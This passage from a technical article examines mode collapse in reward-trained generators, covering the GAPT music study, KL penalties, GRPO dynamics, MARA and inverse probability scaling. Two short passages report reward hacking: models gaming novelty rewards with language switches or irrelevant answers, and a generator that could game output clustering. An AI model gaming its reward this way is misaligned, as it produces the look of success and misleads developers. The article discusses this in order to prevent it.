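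GAPT's advantage in harmony is less certain. Its lead over ReaLchords on held-out songs was smaller than the variation between GAPT's runs, and ReaLchords did slightly better on Wikifonia. GAPT's chords also contained 3.18 different notes on average, against 3.00 without the discriminator. A chord with more notes is more likely to include the melody note by chance, which could account for part of the difference.

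Wu and colleagues also had the systems play with a second generator that improvised melodies in response to the chords. GAPT scored 0.648 for harmony and 12.9 for variety, compared with 0.540 and 5.7 without the discriminator. The likelihood-trained generator scored highest on both, with 0.650 and 18.1, probably because its partner adapted to it. It no longer had the highest harmony score when it played with people.

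The weights of the three reward terms also mattered. Doubling the coherence reward changed little, but doubling the adversarial reward lowered harmony on held-out songs from 0.497 to 0.456 and did not increase variety. Without the rule-based penalties, the generator began writing invalid sequences, in which chords did not follow the required pattern of a start and a continuation. The discriminator did not prevent this, even though no real song contains such sequences. Restoring only the penalty for invalid output fixed the problem, but harmony and variety were slightly lower than in full GAPT.

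### The study with 12 musicians

Twelve experienced musicians played with the likelihood-trained generator, ReaLchords and GAPT, without knowing which was which. With each system they played a fixed melody, improvised with a change of key halfway through, and then improvised while watching the upcoming chords on screen. Each task lasted one or two minutes. The musicians rated how well the harmony matched, how quickly the system adapted and how much control they felt they had, each from 1 to 5.

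GAPT had the highest average on all three questions. Its lead over ReaLchords was statistically significant for speed of adaptation and for control, but not for how well the harmony matched. One musician complained that ReaLchords "just keeps giving me the same two chords". This fits the measurements, in which the two systems differed much more in variety than in harmony.

The study is small and does not isolate the discriminator's effect. ReaLchords was trained on only one of the three song collections and without the entropy bonus, and the musicians did not try GAPT without its discriminator. The simulations are therefore better evidence that the discriminator restored variety. The live sessions show that musicians noticed and liked the more varied system.

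### Choosing between the two anchors

| | KL penalty | Discriminator added to the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the output with | A frozen model | Real sequences |
| Extra cost | Memory for the reference model and one pass through it per sample | Real sequences, and a second network to train and run |
| Stability | The target never moves, but a low coefficient allows collapse and a high one stops learning | The reward changes during training, so the two networks need a rule that keeps them in balance |
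| Lets through | Collapse onto anything the reference model writes fairly often, and the reference model's own faults | Faults the discriminator has not learned to spot, and a poor fit to the input if it sees only the output |
| Holds back | Good output that the reference model rarely writes | Good output unlike anything in the data |

For mode collapse, the main difference between a KL penalty and a discriminator is that the KL penalty only slightly penalizes realistic outputs that the generator produces too often, while a discriminator that keeps learning scores them lower as they become more common.

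The KL penalty is much easier to try, so a sensible first step is a few short runs with coefficients spaced by factors of about three and chosen to suit the size of the reward gaps. If variety falls at every coefficient that lets the reward rise, a discriminator is worth the extra work, provided there is a good collection of real sequences to train it on. GAPT used both the penalty and a discriminator and still needed a simple rule against invalid output. For mathematics and code, where the aim is not to imitate human solutions, a more natural way to preserve variety is to mix in correct answers from an earlier checkpoint, as Huang and colleagues did.

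## Recognising mode collapse and preserving variety

A generator also loses variety when it stops producing bad outputs, so a developer who suspects mode collapse has to measure variety among good outputs only. For melodies, the developer can take the same number of melodies from each checkpoint, all above a fixed quality threshold, and compare the sets' Vendi scores. A falling score means that kinds of good melody are disappearing, and the best remedy depends on why.

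### Three causes of collapse

A discriminator scores one sequence at a time, so its scores don't measure whether the generator covers everything in the data. Suppose real melodies come in three equally common kinds, and the generator writes only two of them, each half the time. An ideal discriminator gives both kinds a score of (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/2) = 0.4. Because the scores are equal, the advantages are zero and the policy gradient changes nothing. The discriminator would give the missing kind a score of 1, but the generator never writes such a melody, so that score never enters an update. If the generator still wrote the third kind 1% of the time, the score would be 0.97, and a group of 64 samples would have a 47% chance of containing one. A discriminator that keeps learning can therefore restore a rare kind of output, as GAPT's did with chords, but not an absent one.

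Collapse can also come from the objective, because one best output is enough to maximise the average reward. If outputs A and B both earn a reward of 1, a generator that always writes A scores the same as one that writes both. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* describes this objective as flat, meaning that every mixture of correct answers gets the same value, so nothing restores variety once the generator has lost it.

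When every output earns the same reward, chance in sampling is enough to reduce variety. In translation, a constant reward sharpened the distribution because each update made whichever output the program had drawn more likely. Wang and colleagues, who trained the small path-finding transformer, prove that such updates reduce variety on average even after every output is correct.

Their proof assumes no baseline. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so a group in which every answer is correct produces no update. But if a group contains correct answer A twice, correct answer B once and one wrong answer, A is reinforced twice as strongly as B.

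Repeating a run with different random seeds helps identify the cause of mode collapse. If the runs settle on different outputs, chance probably decided the result. If they all settle on the output that was most common at the start, a feedback effect in the policy gradient is the likelier cause.

### How the more likely of two equal outputs pulls ahead

Sinha and colleagues derive this feedback by treating each complete output i as a single choice with its own logit z_i. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities p_i, and the objective is the average reward J = Σ p_k r_k. The derivative of p_k with respect to z_i is p_k(1 − p_i) if k = i and −p_k p_i otherwise, so

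∂J/∂z_i = p_i r_i − p_i Σ p_k r_k = p_i a_i

where a_i is the advantage of output i. For a softmax, ln(p_i/p_j) equals z_i − z_j. If training follows the gradient in very small steps, the log ratio of two outputs therefore changes at the rate

d/dt ln(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

In the earlier example, A, B and C have rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A therefore gets a push of 0.10 and B a push of 0.06, so the log ratio of A to B grows at a rate of 0.04.

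A and B each always have an advantage equal to C's probability, so the rate is (p_A − p_B) p_C. The rate approaches zero as C, the bad output, disappears. The table shows the values the formula gives over time, measured as the number of updates multiplied by the step size.

| Time | C | A | B | Ratio of A to B | Rate of change of the log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50% | 30% | 1.7 | 0.04 |
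| 63 | 1% | 78% | 21% | 3.8 | 0.006 |
| 570 | 0.1% | 90% | 10% | 9.5 | 0.0008 |
| 5,300 | 0.01% | 96.5% | 3.5% | 28 | 0.00009 |

Sinha and colleagues describe the growth of the ratio as exponential and collapse as inevitable, whatever the exploration strategy, entropy bonus or optimisation algorithm. Exponential growth requires a constant rate, and at a rate of 0.04 the ratio would pass 20 by time 63 and ten billion by time 570. Under their formula, the ratio grows without limit, but eventually only in proportion to the square root of time. A small lead also stays small for a long time. If A starts at 40.4% and B at 39.6%, A is only about 13% more common than B when C has fallen to 0.1%.

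The drift also depends on the optimisation algorithm. The natural policy gradient, which measures each step by how much it changes the probabilities, moves each logit by its advantage alone. The log ratio then changes at the rate r_i − r_j, which is zero for A and B, so their ratio stays at 1.7. An entropy bonus or a KL penalty adds a term to the rate, which can stop the drift.

By contrast, GRPO speeds up the collapse. Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies every push by the same factor, so the probabilities pass through the same values sooner. With very large groups, C would reach 0.1% at about time 35 instead of 570, and A would again be 9.5 times as common as B. The feedback can therefore matter within an ordinary training run, but its speed and outcome are not fixed.

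### Does a KL penalty prevent collapse?

With a KL penalty, the best generator multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by e^(R/β). *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* points out that this factor is never zero. If the reference model gives every output some probability, so does the best generator, and the paper concludes that the generator cannot collapse. It adds that the best generator concentrates on the outputs with the highest rewards as β approaches zero.

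GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the same optimum. They compare two outputs:

ln[π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = ln[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [R(y₁) − R(y₂)]/β

With a β of 0.001, which they describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 adds 100 to the log ratio and makes the better output about 10⁴³ times as likely. The other output still has a nonzero probability, but nobody will ever sample it. Both calculations are correct, and the two papers differ only in what they count as collapse. A developer who wants varied output needs good outputs to appear in a sample of realistic size, so GX-Chen and colleagues' definition is more useful.

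The formula also gives the coefficient β at which two outputs become equally likely. In one of their examples, the rarer output has a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95 under the reference model, while the more common one has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05. They are equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90 ≈ 0.13. A lower β makes the rarer, higher-reward output more likely than the common one, while a higher β does the opposite.

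When two outputs have equal rewards, β drops out of their probability ratio, which stays the same as in the reference model. In the running example, the penalised optimum at a small β is 62.5% A and 37.5% B, the same proportions as among the reference model's correct answers. If the reference model writes one correct proof a thousand times as often as another, the optimal policy will too. The penalty preserves this imbalance but doesn't create it, so "designed to mode collapse" describes small coefficients with unequal rewards better than it describes right-or-wrong rewards.

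An experiment in the same paper supports this distinction. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write either 1 or 2 at random, and gave either answer a reward of 1. Across a range of coefficients and random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up producing only one of the two numbers. Most settled on 1, which was more likely under the starting model, but some settled on 2. At the penalised optimum, 1 would still have been the more common answer, so the runs that settled on 2 had not reached it. Feedback and chance during training must have caused at least the collapses to 2.

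The direction of the penalty makes more difference than the paper's conclusion suggests. GX-Chen and colleagues also derive the optimum for the opposite divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), whose gradient GRPO follows when it puts the K3 estimate in the loss:

π*(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

Here Λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose two outputs are equally likely under the reference model and earn rewards of 1 and 0.9. At β = 0.001, this formula gives the second output a probability of about 0.5%, so 1,000 samples would contain it about five times. The usual penalty also heavily favours the first output, but it leaves the second with a probability of about 10⁻⁴³, which makes it practically impossible to find.

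### Right-or-wrong rewards in a limited model

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, published in May 2026, studies what happens when the network cannot represent the optimum. With rewards of 0 and 1, the ideal result is the filtered model, which is the reference model with its wrong answers removed. Of all the generators that are always right, it is the closest to the reference, so a very small KL penalty selects it.

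The paper tests this on sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, as they do in nine of the 27 possible sequences. The starting model produces a correct sequence about 35% of the time. The model being trained chooses the last token based only on the middle one, so it cannot use the first. Its safest strategy is to repeat one token throughout the sequence.

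| KL coefficient | Entropy | Most common sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%) |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0 and gives 49% of its probability to the six correct sequences that the trained model drops. The paper attributes the loss of variety to the objective, since the same limited network can come much closer to the filtered model. But the version that covers the filtered model best is right only 39% of the time, so keeping the variety in such a limited network means losing almost all of the gain in accuracy.

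Large language models can look back at all earlier tokens, so they are less limited in this way. Another test in the paper is more relevant to them, because it used a network that could represent the filtered model exactly. This network still collapsed at small coefficients, because the steep early gain in accuracy drove it towards a single sequence. Starting from a solution found with a moderate coefficient substantially reduced the collapse, so a developer could try a fairly large coefficient first and lower it gradually.

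For right-or-wrong rewards, the paper also shows how to choose the coefficient from a target success rate μ. If the starting model succeeds with probability s, the optimum reaches μ when

β = 1 / (ln[μ/(1 − μ)] + ln[(1 − s)/s])

To reach 90% accuracy, β should be 0.23 if the starting model is right 10% of the time and 0.46 if it is right half the time. A coefficient of 0.001 is hundreds of times smaller, so it does much less to preserve variety and adds almost nothing to the ideal accuracy. The formula assumes raw rewards, so it needs adjusting for GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

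### Falling entropy in language models

Entropy often falls as reward rises because the policy gradient tends to strengthen outputs that are already likely. For a softmax, the rate of change of entropy is

dH/dt = −Cov(ln p_i, dz_i/dt)

where the covariance weights each output by its probability. Entropy falls if the likelier outputs also receive the larger increases in their logits.

At the start of the running example, entropy falls at a rate of 0.032. Of this, 0.004, or about 12%, comes from A gaining probability relative to B. The rest comes from the wrong answer C becoming less likely, which is the purpose of training. Measuring entropy among only the correct answers would separate the two effects.

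Ganqu Cui and colleagues studied this loss of entropy in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), which GX-Chen and colleagues cite as evidence that reward training improves quality but reduces variety.

How much variety a model appears to lose in training depends on how variety is measured, so tracking only wording can mislead. GX-Chen and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on chat prompts, with a rating model as the reward, and tested it on creative questions. The score for variety of wording rose from 0.413 to 0.497, while the score for variety of meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.193. The number of functionally different answers hardly changed, at 3.96 compared with 4.01.

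### Do untuned models catch up over many attempts?

If reward training only makes a model's existing solutions more likely, the untuned model should match the trained one given enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues raised this possibility in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* cites it among several studies in which training on answer checks raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k at large k, sometimes below the untuned model's. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also call this pattern common and argue for replacing the usual KL penalty with other divergences.

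Losing variety among correct answers to a problem cannot by itself lower pass@k on that problem, because pass@k depends only on the total probability of a correct answer, but it can lower pass@k on other problems. Suppose a model uses two methods equally often, one of which solves 80% of new problems and the other the remaining 20%. Its pass@1 is 0.5 and its pass@16 is almost 1. If training leaves only the more successful method, pass@1 rises to 0.8 but pass@16 falls to 0.8.

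A curve of this kind shows that the model has lost methods, but it doesn't rule out that training also adds new ones. In the path-finding experiments, Wang and colleagues argue that the policy gradient beats imitation mainly because the model discovers correct paths missing from its first training data. Continued imitation of the original paths made accuracy on new pairs fall steadily, while reward training raised it at first. These results come from a one-layer network on an artificial graph, so they show that discovery is possible but not how often it happens in large models. Lee, Kang and Hwang still treated the question as open for language models in *SAGE* (May 2026).

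Success after hundreds of attempts is also weak evidence that an untuned model can already reason its way to an answer, since the correct answer may be a lucky guess. A fairer test would count only answers with sound reasoning and use problems that guessing cannot solve.

### Where each remedy leads

Several remedies change the distribution that training aims for. An entropy bonus adds the generator's entropy, multiplied by a weight α, to the objective. Mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA), from GX-Chen and colleagues, keeps the KL penalty but gives extra reward to good outputs that the reference model rarely produces. Inverse probability scaling, from Sinha and colleagues, divides each output's reward by how often the generator produces it.

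The table shows B's share of A and B combined at the optimum when each of these remedies is applied to the running example, with A's reward fixed at 1 and C's at 0. The coefficients α and β are both 0.1, and MARA counts rewards of 0.8 or more as good.

| Objective | B earns 1 | B earns 0.9 | B earns 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward alone | Falls towards 0 | Falls towards 0 | Falls towards 0 |
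| KL penalty | 37.5% | 18% | 0.05% |
| Entropy bonus | 50% | 27% | 0.09% |
| KL penalty with MARA | 50% | 50% | 0.05% |
| Inverse probability scaling | 50% | 47% | 23% |

MARA treats all good outputs alike and suppresses poor ones. Inverse probability scaling makes each output's probability proportional to its reward, so mediocre outputs can together take most of the probability when there are many of them. If two outputs earn 1 and a hundred earn 0.1, the two best together get only 17% of the probability. This problem does not arise with right-or-wrong rewards.

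### Entropy bonuses and rewards for novelty

An entropy bonus works less well for text than in a three-output example, because text has far more bad outputs than good ones. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ sequences of 20 words. At α = 0.01, the optimal policy makes a correct sequence about 10⁴³ times as likely as a wrong one, which is far too little to outweigh the number of wrong ones. Developers therefore have to keep the bonus very small, and then it may not prevent collapse. A KL penalty avoids pushing the model towards nonsense, because the reference model gives nonsense almost no probability.

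In one grid experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave two destinations the same reward, but the agent could reach one by 35 routes and the other by seven. Trained by GRPO with an entropy bonus, the agent reached both early in training but ended up going almost always to the destination with more routes. An entropy bonus on routes favours that destination, because choosing uniformly among all 42 routes would lead there 83% of the time.

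How much variety a generator keeps after reward training depends partly on the reward. A novelty reward compares each output with the others for the same prompt and favours the unusual ones. Darling, a method by Li, Zhang and colleagues, rewards both quality and diversity. On five benchmarks of instruction following and creative writing, it produced better and more novel outputs than training on quality alone. They also report higher pass@1 and pass@k on competition mathematics.

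A novelty reward is easy to hack, because a strange answer is usually a novel one. *Forty Shades of Blue* mentions models that switched language or gave irrelevant or wordy responses. To prevent this, it rewards diversity only if an output passes a quality threshold, which it sets for each prompt with a frozen reference model. Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.1 for novelty, while another scores 0.3 and 0.8. Adding the two scores ranks the second answer higher, at 1.1 to 1.0. With a quality threshold of 0.5, the second answer gets no credit for novelty, so its total falls to 0.3 and the first ranks higher.

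### Matching a target distribution

MARA chooses one good output z as an anchor, normally the one that the reference model finds most likely, and changes the reward of every good output y to

R(z) + β(ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y))

In the running example with β = 0.1, A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1, while B gets 1 + 0.1 × ln(0.5/0.3) = 1.05. The bonus exactly cancels the reference model's preference for A, so the optimal policy gives both outputs the same probability.

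On the task of writing 1 or 2, many MARA runs produced the two numbers almost equally often and were still correct. MARA's benefit on the creative questions was less certain. Its answers scored 1.45 or 1.60 with a separate rating model, depending on the direction of the KL penalty, compared with 1.32 for GRPO. It produced 4.14 or 4.62 functionally different answers, compared with 3.96 for GRPO. But the standard errors were about 0.1 for the rating and 0.25 for the count, and variety of meaning did not improve.

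FlowRL, which Zhu, Cheng and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a generator to match a distribution set by the rewards instead of maximising the average reward. Sinha and colleagues compared it with GRPO and their own method on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles that each have several valid answers. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model and measured the share of all valid answers the model found within a fixed number of samples.

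| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Logical expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| GRPO with inverse probability scaling | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

FlowRL did worse than GRPO on two of the three tasks. On the grid with four equally rewarded regions, it also concentrated on one region, and its distance from the target distribution matched GRPO's to two significant figures. This is surprising for a method designed to match a distribution, and the comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, so an independent test would be needed before ruling FlowRL out.

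Other distribution-matching methods change the divergence. *Beyond Mode Collapse* argues that the usual KL direction reinforces the first successful solution that GRPO finds, and proposes training towards a distribution over several solutions instead. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* describes related experiments that targeted the filtered model directly. Divergences that penalised omissions more heavily gave more variety but lower precision, so the developer still had to choose a balance between the two.

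A model can also give several answers in one response. *Escaping the Mode* trains models to do this on general and medical questions. Their answers were more varied, included the correct one more often, and took fewer tokens than repeated samples from a model trained to give a single answer. This method suits a list of possible diagnoses better than music, where each piece has to stand alone.

### Dividing the reward by an output's frequency

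ORGAN divided the reward of an exactly repeated sequence by its number of copies in 2017. Inverse probability scaling turns this idea into a general rule, replacing r_i with r_i/p_i and treating p_i as a constant when it computes the gradient. The logits then change at the rate

dz_i/dt = r_i − p_i Σ r_k

In the running example, the rewards add up to 2. A's rate is 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0, B's is 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.4 and C's is 0 − 0.2 × 2 = −0.4. The log ratio of A to B now changes at a rate of −0.4 instead of +0.04, so B catches up until A and B each have half the probability.

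In practice, the program estimates p_i from the group. Suppose a group of eight contains A five times and B three times. Plain GRPO would give all eight a zero advantage. With scaling, the rewards are 1/0.625 = 1.6 for A and 1/0.375 = 2.67 for B, so each copy of A gets an advantage of −0.77 and each copy of B gets 1.29.

The method has no effect if every output in the group is different. In a group of eight, each output then has a frequency of 1/8, so the program multiplies every reward by eight, and GRPO's normalisation cancels the factor. Long texts and melodies almost never repeat exactly, so the program must first cluster outputs that count as the same.

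Grouping mathematical solutions by their final answer does not help either. All the correct solutions then fall into one group and receive the same scaled reward, and all the wrong ones still earn zero. With only two different rewards, GRPO produces the same advantages as before. The groups have to be narrower than one per final answer but broader than one per exact wording, for example one per method of proof.

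This step was easy on HypoSpace because Sinha and colleagues could compare the structure of two graphs exactly, or reduce two logical expressions to a standard form. The puzzles were also small enough to list every valid answer, with graphs of only four nodes. The method's share of valid causal graphs varied irregularly with its settings, from 17.6% to 43.9% over 15 combinations of group size and a lower limit on the estimated frequency. The comparison used the best of the 15, 43.9%. Even the worst was above GRPO's 16.0%, so the finding that the method beats GRPO is more reliable than the size of the gap.

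The evidence from molecule design is weaker. In one task with a budget of 5,000 reward calculations, inverse probability scaling found 1,478 different high-scoring molecules, while the standard method, REINVENT, found one. In a task of the same name, GX-Chen and colleagues needed only about 1,400 calculations to find 100 such molecules with REINVENT. Much of the reported advantage may therefore come from an unusually poor REINVENT run. On a second task, where REINVENT worked normally, it found 5,695 molecules and inverse probability scaling found 7,371.

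For essays or melodies, a program could group outputs by the similarity of their embeddings or ask a language model which ones share the same central idea. A generator could exploit this grouping by making superficial changes that put the same melody in a new group. Developers should therefore read or listen to pairs of outputs from different groups during training and use a separate measure to check whether variety has increased.
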